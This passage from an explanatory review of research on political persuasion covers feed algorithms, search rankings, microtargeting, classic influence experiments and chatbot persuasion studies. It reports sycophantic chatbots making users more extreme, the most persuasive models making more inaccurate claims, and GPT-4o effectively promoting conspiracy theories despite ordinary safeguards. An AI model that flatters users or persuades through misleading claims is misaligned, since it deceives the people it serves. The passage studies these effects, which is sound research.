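Two later teams found ways to experiment on X, formerly Twitter, without the company's help, and both found effects.

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports a ten-day experiment with 1,256 users during the 2024 presidential campaign. A browser extension intercepted each participant's feed, and a language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes. The extension then moved those posts up or down. Participants' feelings towards the other party shifted by about two points on a 100-point scale, becoming warmer with less of this content and colder with more. Daniel Gayo Avello, a computer scientist at the University of Oviedo, called the method "tremendously astute" in comments to Science Media Centre Spain because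 it overcame an obstacle that had seemed insurmountable.

Two points is a small change. The experiment changed how much hostility people saw, so it doesn't test whether like-minded content polarizes them. A feed could be full of posts the reader agrees with but contain little hostility, or it could be full of hostile posts from both sides.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested X's actual algorithm in the summer of 2023, when users could choose between a ranked "For you" feed and a chronological "Following" feed. The researchers paid people to use a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the study. Because 24% had been using the chronological feed beforehand, the researchers could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

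Switching the algorithm off changed no political attitude, as on Facebook, but switching it on moved people towards conservative positions by 0.12 SD on an index of all the questions about policy and current events (95% interval 0.04 to 0.21). That would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. The share who considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable rose from 19.6% to 25.2%. Neither switch changed party loyalty or affective polarization.

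The researchers' explanation is that the algorithm introduced people to accounts that they then chose to follow. Among those who switched to the ranked feed, the share following at least one conservative account rose from 8.0% to 11.7%. Their chronological feeds, which show only accounts they follow, would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of people who had never switched. If this explanation is right, turning the algorithm off would leave most of its earlier effect in place.

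If that is right, the Facebook experiments could not have detected the main effect of ranking, because it had happened years earlier. But the contrast may also reflect prior differences between the groups, since people who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older, better educated and keener on hard news. Adjusting for these differences did not remove the contrast, but adjustment can't account for unmeasured traits, such as wanting to control what one sees. Only 1,206 participants started on the chronological feed, and nobody has yet repeated the experiment on another platform.

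The Facebook and X results also conflict less than their headlines suggest. On Facebook, Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 SD or more, so they could have missed an effect slightly smaller than the one on X. They mostly measured polarization and party-related attitudes. On X, too, measures of partisanship and polarization did not change, but opinions on current news did.

X's algorithm raised the conservative share of political posts shown to Democrats from 5.4% in the chronological feed to 9.3% in the ranked one, whereas the filter bubble Pariser predicted would have reduced it. The algorithm favoured activists from the user's own side, but overall it made the feeds of Democrats, Republicans and independents more conservative. It also cut posts from news organizations from 27% of the feed to 11%. The persuasion seems to have worked mainly on Republicans and independents,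 although the sample was too small to be sure.

For the persuasion threat model, a feed that leans the same way for everyone is more worrying than a filter bubble. A filter bubble shows people what they already like, so it would hide the message of an operator trying to win a referendum from the operator's opponents. A uniform lean would be far more useful to that operator, and the feed's owner can change it without telling anyone. The lean in X's feed does not show that its owner arranged it. An earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content in 2016, long before Elon Musk bought the company.

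This threat therefore does not require filter bubbles, although evidence for them would support it. A filter bubble might keep people from seeing rebuttals of a falsehood they already believe, but an operator can influence people who see plenty of both sides.

### Search engines that favour a candidate

A search company could bias its rankings in the same way. Epstein and Robertson (2015) named this possibility in *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact on the outcomes of elections*. In most of their experiments, Americans read short descriptions of the two main candidates in Australia's 2010 election, then researched them on a mock search engine for up to 15 minutes. Everyone could open the same web pages, but some participants saw the pages favouring one candidate ranked first, while others saw those favouring the rival first.

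Across five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India, Epstein and Robertson concluded that biased rankings could shift preferences by 20% or more. Many participants did not notice the bias, especially when the researchers disguised it by placing a page for the other candidate near the top.

The 20% is the relative increase in the number of people who prefer the favoured candidate, so if 50 out of 100 people preferred that candidate before the search, 60 would afterwards. That is a very large effect by the standards of political persuasion. But the American participants knew almost nothing about the Australian candidates and had no other source of information during the experiment. The final experiment was more realistic because it recruited undecided Indian voters during their country's 2014 election, and rankings influenced them too.

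Epstein, Robertson and colleagues replicated their own finding in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (2017), with a shift of 39.0% compared with 37.1% in an earlier experiment of the same kind. A warning about the bias reduced the shift to 22.1%, and a more detailed warning reduced it to 13.8%. Only alternating the results, so that neither candidate had an advantage, eliminated it.

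In an independent test, however, Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021, *This Is Not What We Ordered*) gave people with mild opinions on five debated topics search results that were balanced overall but ordered with different degrees of bias. The order made no difference to how much people changed their minds. An exploratory analysis suggested that they moved towards the majority view among the pages they opened.

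These findings are compatible if the order of search results influences people by determining which pages they read. Someone who opens only the first few pages about an unknown politician will get one side, while someone who opens several pages on a familiar topic will get both and already has an opinion to compare them with. The effect is therefore most plausible for obscure candidates, local elections and technical referendum questions. For a well-known presidential candidate, the laboratory figures are almost certainly far too high. None of these experiments shows that a real search engine has favoured anyone.

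### Chatbots that agree with their users

A chatbot writes its own answer to a question the user has worded, whereas a feed selects from what other people have written. It also usually gives one answer, while a search engine gives a page of links. A chatbot could therefore narrow what people learn without storing any data about them.

*The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies on Google, ChatGPT and other systems. People tended to choose search terms that reflected what they already believed, and the systems answered narrowly. Someone who asks about the health risks of caffeine, for example, will mostly read about risks. When the researchers had a system give broader answers than the question called for, people changed their beliefs more. This effect doesn't depend on Pariser's mechanism or Sunstein's, because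 two people who typed the same question could get the same one-sided answer.

People may ask more one-sided questions when they search by conversation. Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, had people research controversial topics with either a conventional search engine or a chatbot-style one. Those who used the chatbot asked more questions that favoured their existing view. This tendency was stronger when the researchers had instructed the chatbot to agree with the user's opinion.

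Many chatbots are sycophantic, meaning they tend to agree with the user. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of this in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, with 3,285 participants, four political topics and four language models. After a brief conversation with an agreeable chatbot, people held more extreme views and felt more certain of them. A chatbot that challenged them had the opposite effect. The increases came mainly from the agreeable chatbot's one-sided facts, while its validation was what people enjoyed. Participants preferred the agreeable chatbot and considered it unbiased.

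These experiments are the closest thing to direct evidence for an AI echo chamber, and they found a change in attitudes, which the feed studies often did not. However, the researchers built the chatbots to agree or disagree and measured opinions straight afterwards. Ordinary assistants are less consistent, and a view that hardens during a conversation may soften within a week. The experiments also don't measure how often people have such conversations, and chatbot users rarely discuss politics.

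The null results from Facebook only partly apply to chatbots. Malhotra's reasons still hold, since political attitudes are still hard to change and a chatbot is only one source among many. The finding that few people live in echo chambers across all their media should also hold as long as people keep using other media.

But search and social media widened people's news diets largely by accident, by showing unfamiliar outlets to people who had come for something else, and this may not carry over to chatbots. A chatbot that answers only what it is asked produces fewer such accidents. A chatbot's political answer is also entirely about politics, whereas politics was a small part of the feeds that Facebook's researchers adjusted. And the Facebook experiments took away something people had lived with for years, while chatbots are still new to many of their users. The people on X who switched the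 algorithm on are a better comparison, and their opinions did change.

An agreeable chatbot is a poor tool for rigging a referendum, however. If it agrees with everyone, it makes both sides more certain and may not change the result. It could change the result if one side used it much more than the other, or if greater certainty brought more of one side's supporters to the polls. An operator who wanted to convert people would have to make the chatbot disagree with them, but in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues, people regarded the disagreeing chatbot as biased and chose to avoid it.

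## Whether fitting a message to the person makes it more persuasive

Many warnings about AI persuasion assume that tailored messages work better than general ones. Political parties' use of digital targeting does not by itself show that this is true. *Who Do Parties Target?*, a study of 2.5 million Facebook and Instagram advertisements from 113 national elections in 95 countries, found that such targeting had become a nearly universal part of campaigning. But Gahn and Kruschinski (2026), in *Targeting and/or tailoring⁈*, distinguish targeting, which is deciding whom an advertisement should reach, from tailoring, which is adapting what it says to those people. A party can send one standard advertisement to selected people and may gain from this even if tailoring is useless, for example by reminding its own supporters to vote. Hove, Hobolt and colleagues (2026), in *Preaching to the choirs*,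 note that earlier research, most of it American, suggests campaigns use microtargeting to mobilize existing supporters rather than to win new ones.

Tailoring a message to someone's personality works only if the campaign can find out what the person is like and a message that fits persuades better than one that doesn't. Errors in assessing personality quickly erase the gain from tailoring.

Suppose that half of 10,000 voters are introverts and half are extraverts. A tailored message persuades 6% of the people whose personality it fits and 4% of the others, while a general message persuades 5% of everyone. A campaign that knew every voter's personality would persuade 600 people with tailored messages, compared with 500 with the general one. If it instead guessed personality from online behaviour and was right 57% of the time, it would persuade 6% of 5,700 people and 4% of 4,300, or 514 in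 total, so tailoring would gain 14 people rather than 100. If an ill-fitting message persuaded only 3%, the same campaign would persuade 471 people, fewer than with the general message.

In *The (In)effectiveness of psychological targeting*, Perla, Maran and colleagues (2026) combined the results of 41 studies and found that digital footprints predict only about 5% of the variance in personality, a correlation of about 0.22. If personality and the predictions both follow bell curves, someone using such predictions to sort people into the more and less extraverted halves would realistically be right about 57% of the time. A campaign could be right more often by writing only to the people it was surest about, but it would reach fewer people.

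### From Facebook Likes to Cambridge Analytica

Psychological targeting is microtargeting based on inferred personality traits. Behavioral Scientist's *Weapons of Mass Persuasion* credits David Stillwell and Michal Kosinski with the idea of predicting personality from social media data. Stillwell's Facebook application, myPersonality, gathered millions of users' Likes and their answers to a personality questionnaire.

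*Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) used these data in three real advertising campaigns. Facebook let advertisers select people by what they had liked but not by personality, so the researchers picked Likes typical of a trait, such as "Stargate" for introverts and "Making People Laugh" for extraverts.

The largest campaign advertised a beauty retailer to more than three million women in Britain, with some advertisements designed for introverts and others for extraverts. Of about 1.58 million women who saw an advertisement that matched their presumed personality, 238 bought something. Of about 1.55 million who saw a mismatched one, 152 did. Matching raised purchases by about half, or five for every 100,000 women. Matching did not change how many women clicked.

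In the second campaign, for a crossword app, people were 1.31 times as likely to install the app after seeing a matching advertisement as after seeing a mismatched one. The gain came mainly from people low in openness to experience, a trait that reflects how far someone prefers novelty to convention. Neither of the first two campaigns included a general advertisement, so we can't tell how much the matching ones helped and how much the mismatched ones hurt. The third campaign compared tailored text with a company's standard text for a puzzle game, and the tailored text led to about 15% more installations. But everyone in that campaign belonged to the same, mostly introverted audience, so the tailored text may have done better partly because it was a better advertisement for anyone.

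Dean Eckles and colleagues objected that the people who saw the different advertisements were not a random sample of each audience. An advertiser chooses an audience, but Facebook's software then selects which members see each advertisement, prioritising those predicted to respond. The matching advertisements might therefore have reached women who were more likely to buy anyway. Matz and colleagues conceded in *Reply to Eckles et al* that such software can threaten the validity of field studies but argued that it was unlikely to explain their pattern of results.

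The problem persists. The American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data?* (2025) describes research that demonstrated the same uneven delivery in a real test of competing advertisements. The researchers still recommend such tests to advertisers who only want to know which advertisement will do best on the same platform with the same settings. A political operator buying Facebook advertisements could also find the tests sufficient, since the operator would not care whether the wording or the delivery had won the votes. But if the delivery was responsible, we can't infer anything from the result about a chatbot, which doesn't choose who talks to it.

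The consulting firm Cambridge Analytica made psychological targeting notorious. It obtained data on more than 50 million Facebook users, and its chief executive, Alexander Nix, showed an audience a map of Iowa on which he could select voters by party, age, interests and personality. This shows that the firm could sort voters, but not how accurately it did so or whether its messages changed their minds.

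Researchers give different accounts of the firm's work. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) says that the firm used the data in the 2016 American presidential election. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) mentions reports that the firm used the data in the Brexit referendum. Britain's Information Commissioner concluded in 2020 that the firm had taken no part in the referendum campaign beyond some early enquiries, and that most of its methods were familiar and used widely available technology.

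There is better evidence that targeted advertising affected the 2016 American election, but it concerns targeting by race and place rather than personality. Kim, Dahlke and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout*, had about 13,500 Americans install software that recorded the advertisements they saw in the six weeks before the vote. Advertisements that discouraged voting went disproportionately to non-white people in majority-minority counties in battleground states. One buyer, a Russian influence operation, had selected its audience by interests such as "Martin Luther King, Jr." Official voting records showed that turnout was about 1.9% lower among people who had seen such advertisements than among similar people who hadn't.

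The study was observational. Although the researchers adjusted for 35 characteristics, Facebook may have picked out people who were less likely to vote because of differences these did not capture. If the effect is real, it came from choosing whom to discourage and did not require writing a different message for each person.

### Tests with political messages

The most encouraging result for microtargeters comes from an experiment by Ben Tappin and colleagues (2023), in which targeting helped on an immigration policy but not clearly on basic income. The researchers first measured how well existing messages worked on different kinds of people, then showed new participants the message that had worked best on people like them. According to MIT News, selecting messages by a single attribute, such as party, could be 70% more effective than showing everyone the one message expected to work best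 overall. Adding attributes such as age and moral values brought no further benefit. *Political micro targeting*, a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, adds that targeting more than doubled the effect on the immigration issue but gave no advantage in another test, which targeted different attitudes for different people.

Hackenburg and Margetts gave GPT-4 up to nine facts about a participant, such as age and party, and asked it to write a new message of about 200 words for that person. Other participants received a message tailored to somebody else's attributes, or the best general message GPT-4 could write. The table shows how far each type of message moved opinion, in percentage points, compared with a control group.

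| Issue | Tailored to the reader | Tailored to the wrong attributes | General message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 8.03 | 6.37 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 4.21 | 11.94 |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 0.96 | 8.37 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 0.14 | 1.07 |
| Weighted average | 4.83 | 3.12 | 6.20 |

The average difference between tailored and general messages could be due to chance, but the general message was clearly better on China and NATO. Giving GPT-4 another fact about the reader added only 0.13 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

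Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the same argument may work best for most people. GPT-4 may also have lacked information about what each group believed, or it may have written for a stereotype, such as a typical Democrat, and put off the many Democrats who don't fit that stereotype. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts deny having concluded that personalization is ineffective, and say that their result may be a lower bound on what AI can do.

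Tappin and colleagues probably found a gain partly because they had measured which messages worked on whom, whereas GPT-4's messages were based on guesses. Clogger, the imaginary campaign machine that learns by trial and error, would resemble their experiment. It would need many responses to learn from, though, and the finding that one attribute was enough suggests that it would end up with a few versions of a message rather than millions.

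Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found no clear advantage for tailored messages. In two experiments with nearly 3,700 Americans, on immigration and on school curricula, an AI argued against each participant's views. All the approaches moved people by roughly 2.5 to 4 percentage points. Petrova reports that a check of the texts found the same core facts and claims in every version, so tailoring changed only how the model presented them. The experiments therefore don't show what would happen if a model chose different arguments for different people.

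### A correction and a problem with ratings

Until recently, people who thought personalization made messages more persuasive could cite *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). In that study, 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4 for ten minutes, defending a side the researchers had assigned. The researchers gave some opponents the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. Participants who debated GPT-4 with this information had 81.2% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent afterwards than those who debated a human without it. Human opponents who had the information did no better than those who didn't.

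Comparing GPT-4 with and without personal information isolates the effect of personalization. Salvi and colleagues originally reported a statistically significant difference (P = 0.04) and wrote that microtargeting "strongly outperforms" the ordinary model. They withdrew that claim in September 2026. In *Author Correction*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) attribute it to a calculation error and give a corrected P value of 0.07. The information raised the odds by an estimated 48.7%, but the 95% interval runs from a 2.9% decrease to a 127.6% increase, so personalization may have helped a great deal or not at all. The study still shows that a model with personal information can beat a human debater, but not that it wins because of the information.

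Carrella and colleagues, citing an earlier version of the study, had already written that GPT-4's advantage "dropped significantly" without personal information. Anyone who relies on papers published before the correction could easily repeat the mistake.

Other evidence for tailoring comes from asking people how persuasive they find an advertisement. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) reports four studies of this kind. The research group explains in Scientific American's *Political Ads Tailored to Voters’ Personalities Could Transform the Electoral Landscape* that ChatGPT rewrote neutral public health messages to appeal to people high or low in openness. People consistently rated messages that matched their own level of openness as slightly more persuasive. The researchers calculated that if 100,000 people saw tailored messages, 2,490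 more of them would be persuaded, enough to decide a close election.

That calculation counts people as persuaded if they rate the message above the midpoint of a five-point scale. Nobody measured whether those people changed their opinions or votes, so we can't use the figure to estimate how many votes a campaign would gain.

Carrella and colleagues found the same preference for matching messages in three further studies, which used real political advertisements from Facebook. The preference persisted when a pop-up warned people that an advertisement was probably targeting them. But the studies recruited only people in the top or bottom 30% for openness, who are the easiest to match. Carrella and colleagues defend the use of ratings by pointing to an experiment in which anti-vaping advertisements that people rated as more persuasive later left them less inclined to vape. This is some evidence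 that ratings can predict effects, but Chen and colleagues, who criticized OpenAI for relying on ratings, think ratings rarely do.

The most precise estimate of what personalization adds comes from experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed politics with chatbots. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) gave some models each participant's opinion and written reasons for it. They also trained some models on such information and nine facts about the person's background and politics. On average, personalization moved people a further 0.43 points on a 100-point scale (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method of personalizing added more than one point. A model told only to be as persuasive as it could moved people 8.34 points, about 20 times as much. Moral reframing, which presents an argument in terms of the listener's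 moral values, did worse than this basic instruction.

However, all the chatbots could respond to what people typed, such as a mention of a sick parent or a fear of losing a job. The 0.43 points therefore measure what a file on someone adds beyond what the conversation reveals. The total effect of adapting to the listener could be larger.

Nearly all these political experiments used American or British participants. *AI meets politics* (2026) extends the research to 15 countries and compares AI-written messages that target people by political orientation, age and personality.

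### Two meta-analyses that seem to disagree

A 2022 meta-analysis by Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and colleagues, *Appealing to motivation to change attitudes, intentions, and behavior*, combined the results of 702 experiments with 206,482 participants. The experiments tested whether a message is more persuasive when it matches a person's motives (their goals, needs or values). For instance, a charity might tell ambitious people that volunteers make useful contacts, and tell altruistic people that volunteers help society. The average effect of matching was r = 0.20, which is medium by Funder and Ozer's benchmarks. Other kinds of matching usually have average effects below 0.10.

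Perla and colleagues found that tailoring messages to personality has a negligible effect on behaviour. Their estimate covers the whole process, from predicting personality to changing what people do, and it approached zero once they controlled for flaws in the studies.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from what researchers compared the matching messages with. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues found the largest effects when the alternative was a message that conflicted with people's motives. Such comparisons can mislead. In Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment, a message about NATO tailored to the reader moved opinion nearly six times as far as one tailored to the wrong attributes, but a general message moved it further than either. Without the general message, the result would have looked like strong evidence for microtargeting.

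Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, used all three kinds of message in two experiments on charity appeals, in which people could give away part of a ten-cent bonus. They found a penalty for appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person in the first experiment, and a gain from appeals tailored to the right kind in the second. A campaign that didn't tailor its messages would usually send a good general one instead, so an estimate of the danger added by tailoring should count only the gain.

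The two meta-analyses also measure different outcomes. The 0.20 figure combines attitudes, intentions and behaviour, while the negligible effect that Perla and colleagues report is for behaviour alone. The experiments with real petitions showed that opinions and actions don't always change together.

Finally, in many of the experiments that Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues reviewed, the researchers created the motive themselves, for example by getting people to think about safety before they read a message about it. These experiments produced larger effects than those that measured motives people already had. Psychological targeting relies on existing traits, which the sender can only guess at.

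If matching a message to a perfectly known motive has an effect of r = 0.20, and guesses about the motive correlate with the truth at 0.22, the remaining effect is roughly 0.20 × 0.22 = 0.04, which is below what Funder and Ozer call very small. (The proportion lost is slightly smaller than in the example of introverts and extraverts, because real traits are a matter of degree and most wrong guesses concern people near the middle, for whom the wrong message does little harm.) The two meta-analyses are therefore compatible, and the one by Perla and colleagues is the better guide to what a firm like Cambridge Analytica could achieve.

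Research on targeting people by their Facebook Likes is a poorer guide to chatbots, because people tell chatbots what they want. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues found that messages work better when they match a person's situation than when they match lasting differences between people. A question to a chatbot often reveals a lot about someone's situation, while a Facebook Like from years ago reveals little.

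### Chatbots that remember their users

Some researchers think the political experiments underestimate the effect of personalization because a demographic profile reveals so little about a person. Sandra Matz, who led the 2017 advertising study, and Jacob Teeny argue that tailoring to a trait shouldn't work on people who don't consider that trait important, and that models need richer information, such as a person's moral values. A personal AI assistant could draw on months of conversations, including what its user worries about, whom the user trusts, and which arguments have worked before.

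The experiments in *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) give this argument some support. The researchers had 240 people rank three pharmaceutical stocks, discuss them with an AI that argued for a ranking chosen in advance, and then rank them again. When the AI fitted its arguments to a person's background and values, 59.2% of people reconsidered their ranking, compared with 35.0% when it did not. Its recommendation and evidence were the same in both cases. Matching the AI's style of speech to the person's personality had no reliable effect.

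People felt more influenced by the AI that changed their decisions, but they did not rate it as more trustworthy, correct or intelligent. Ratings can therefore miss real influence as well as suggest influence that isn't there. A company that monitored only user satisfaction would not have noticed this effect.

In an experiment with 407 people, *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) found that personalizing an AI assistant's explanations made it less persuasive. Participants had to decide whether a fictional city should set aside money for the risks of a new flood barrier, as experts recommended. The assistant then argued against the experts. It was most persuasive when its tone was neutral and it did not relate its explanations to the participant's work, studies or hobbies. Adding a warm tone to the personalized explanations restored some of the lost persuasiveness,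 but did not make the assistant more persuasive than the neutral, unpersonalized version.

The two experiments personalized their messages in different ways. A person's values are a reason to prefer one investment to another, but an accountant has no particular reason to reject a flood budget, and an analogy from accounting doesn't provide one. The flood assistant also told people it was basing its explanation on their background, which may have put them off. If the type of personalization explains the different results, personal information makes a message more persuasive when it bears on the decision and can make it less persuasive when it doesn't. Two experiments on such different topics can't establish that, though.

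Yazan and colleagues also describe political experiments by Hause Lin and others that show how easily researchers can overrate personalization. In the first three, every chatbot knew the participant's political preferences, and an analysis afterwards ranked personalization as the most effective strategy. In the fourth, the researchers added a group whose chatbot did not personalize its answers, and found no significant difference.

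Only one of these studies tested memory itself. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version kept summaries of the earlier conversations, another had a profile based on a long questionnaire, and a third had no information about the user. People felt closer to the chatbot and found it more useful as the days passed, but both increased just as fast with the version that had no personal information.

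After the first session, people were less willing to take advice from either personalized version than from the ordinary one. The version with a memory had nothing to remember yet, so the researchers suspect that its instructions to personalize were responsible.

At the end of the study, participants did a task in which the chatbot suggested unusual uses for a household object. Those whose chatbot had a memory accepted slightly more of the plausible suggestions (0.17 SD), but no more of the impossible ones. The rate at which they revealed personal information also grew faster over the five days. Both differences come from exploratory analyses that did not correct for the number of outcomes tested, so they may be due to chance. If they are real, memory could help a persuader gradually, because users who reveal more give the chatbot more information for tailoring its messages.

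This is weak evidence against the argument from memory. Five short conversations are very different from years of daily use, and these chatbots gave advice rather than trying to change anyone's politics. Hackenburg and colleagues provide stronger evidence against the argument, because their models had people's own explanations of their views, which are richer than a demographic profile, and still gained less than a point. But nobody has tested a model that has talked with its users for a year and learned from their reactions what persuades them.

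If that kind of memory matters, the advantage would go mainly to the companies that store the conversations, or to a government with power over them. The privacy rules that Fung and Lessig recommend would keep personal data away from a campaign's machine, but they would do little about an assistant whose users gave it the information themselves.

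## Whether people yield to persuasion in a conversation

If tailoring adds little, an operator can give everyone the same argument, but people still have to accept it. Writers on AI manipulation often cite famous experiments on social influence as evidence that they will. Most of those experiments measured what people said or did under pressure, and few checked whether anyone had changed their mind.

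### The classic experiments

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch had people judge the length of a line after six actors all gave the same wrong answer aloud. People repeated the wrong answer about a third of the time. Axel Franzen and Sebastian Mader got the same result in Switzerland (*The power of social influence*, 2023). When they paid people for correct answers, the rate fell to 25%. When they asked about politics, people followed the group 38% of the time.

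People may say things they don't believe when they are in front of a group. *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change* distinguishes this public compliance from private acceptance, and reports mixed results from replications that used material more ambiguous than Asch's lines. Conformity also depends on unanimity. Asch's participants conformed only 5% to 10% of the time when one other person disagreed with the majority. An operator with a crowd of fake accounts would therefore have to keep out nearly all dissent, which is hard on an open platform. The accounts might also have to pass as members of the target's own group. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* lists a 2019 replication in Bosnia and Herzegovina in which students conformed more when the majority came from their own group.

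In Stanley Milgram's experiments in the 1960s, an experimenter told people to give a stranger what looked like increasingly severe electric shocks. In the best-known version, 65% continued to the highest voltage. Jerry Burger's partial replication, published in 2009, stopped at 150 volts for ethical reasons. At that point 70% were ready to go on, compared with 82.5% in Milgram's version. Many of Milgram's participants protested while they obeyed, so their obedience doesn't show that anyone had persuaded them. Researchers who later studied his archive found that many participants had doubted the shocks were real, which makes the percentages hard to interpret.

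Salespeople and fundraisers use two techniques that psychologists have studied since the 1960s and 1970s. The "foot in the door" begins with a small request and follows it with a larger one. The "door in the face" begins with a request so large that people refuse, then retreats to a modest one. *Hotels re-explored* attributes the second technique's effect to reciprocity, because the retreat looks like a favour that people feel they should return. When Oliver Genschow and colleagues repeated the original door-in-the-face experiment in 2021, the technique raised agreement from 34% to 51%, a gain about half as large as in the original. But a 2012 meta-analysis by Thomas Feeley and colleagues found no significant effect on whether people did what they had agreed to do.

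Subliminal advertising has the weakest evidence behind it. In 1957 the market researcher James Vicary claimed to have increased cola sales at a cinema by flashing messages too briefly for the audience to notice, but he later admitted making up the results. The European ban on subliminal techniques therefore probably covers methods that have little effect.

The table gives average effects from meta-analyses by Rod Bond (2005) on conformity, Alexander Haslam and colleagues (2014) on obedience, and Charles Trappey (1996) on subliminal advertising. The range for the foot-in-the-door technique comes from several meta-analyses, and the figure for the door-in-the-face technique comes from the 2021 replication.

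| Finding | What the experiments measured | Size of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Conformity | Answers in front of a group | 0.89 SD |
| Obedience | Action | 44% obeyed fully, across 21 versions |
| Foot in the door | Agreement to a larger request, sometimes action | r = 0.15 to 0.17 |
| Door in the face | Spoken agreement | 17 percentage points |
| Subliminal advertising | Choice of product | r = about 0.06 |

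Hackenburg and colleagues have since tested the foot-in-the-door technique with chatbots. In their second petition study, they told some models to lead people through increasingly specific commitments, from shared values to an explicit pledge. This raised signing by 20.6 percentage points, only slightly more than the average of 19.7 for all eight strategies.

### Why facts persuaded better than technique

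Experiments with chatbots measure changes of opinion directly. In the largest set, the one that found little benefit from personalization, Hackenburg and colleagues had 76,977 participants talk to one of 19 language models between December 2024 and May 2025. The model argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation. Talking to GPT-4o moved opinion 41% further than reading a 200-word message it had written. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of those conversations remained.

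Larger models persuaded better when the researchers gave them all the same further training. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the original model added 1.8 points. Among commercial models, whose developers do this further training in different ways, size made no reliable difference. Two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points, more than the 3.2 points the researchers would expect to gain by training a model with 100 times the computing power used for the largest models then available.

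To make models more persuasive, the researchers also trained a second model to predict which reply would change a person's opinion most, then had it choose among at least 12 possible replies at each turn. This added 2.3 points for open models, whose weights anyone can download, but only 0.6 points for commercial models. One small open model went from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. Training open models to imitate earlier successful conversations had no clear effect. An operator with modest resources could therefore build an effective persuader without any large AI company's permission, which limits what those companies' campaign restrictions can achieve.

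The instructions given to a model mattered too. Models told to provide facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for those told simply to be persuasive. Models told to use deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out people's views and listens before making a case, did worse than those given the plain instruction, despite the technique's good reputation among political scientists. So did models told to use moral reframing.

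The probable reason is that these techniques left less room for facts. Across the eight instructions, the number of checkable claims in a conversation correlated with its persuasive effect at 0.76, although the 95% interval runs from 0.05 to 0.99. Each extra claim was associated with another 0.3 points of opinion change. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when instructed to provide information, compared with fewer than 10 otherwise. A chatbot that first asks how someone feels about rent control has fewer turns left for evidence about rents. The best-known successes of deep canvassing came from people talking to strangers on their doorsteps, so it may also work for reasons that a chatbot can't reproduce.

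The most persuasive models were often the least accurate. Fact-checking software rated 81% of the models' 466,769 claims as more accurate than not. For the newer GPT-4o, the share fell from 78% under other instructions to 62% when it was instructed to provide information. In the roughly 500 conversations that the researchers expected to be most persuasive, opinion moved by 15.9 points, and about 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

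When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made slightly more false claims but did not become more persuasive, so the false claims may not be what persuaded people. A model that produces facts quickly probably makes more mistakes, and people rarely catch them.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories, and into them

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had 2,190 Americans talk with GPT-4 about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief in it fell by about a fifth on average and had not recovered two months later. The result suggested that chatbots could improve public knowledge, even among people who were widely assumed to ignore evidence.

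The same method can also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, recruited Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and had GPT-4o argue for it or against it. Arguing for it raised belief by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale, and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.9. The sizes of the two effects were not statistically different, although about nine in ten of the theories were false. OpenAI's ordinary safeguards were in place but made little difference, since a version without them raised belief by 13.6 points.

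When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, promoting the theory raised belief by just 4.6 points, while arguing against it worked about as well as before. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote the theory, the model did not do so, and often argued against it instead. In the rest, its effect was about two-thirds as large as usual. It could still mislead people by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context.

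This seems to conflict with the finding that invented information did not help models persuade people about politics. Both results could hold if the topics differ in how many true arguments are available. Each side of a debate about rent control has plenty of true facts to draw on, so a model gains little by inventing more, but few true facts support the claim that the moon landing was faked. If this explanation is right, an operator trying to sway a referendum could usually stay close to the truth, while one who wanted to spread a false story would need a model willing to lie.

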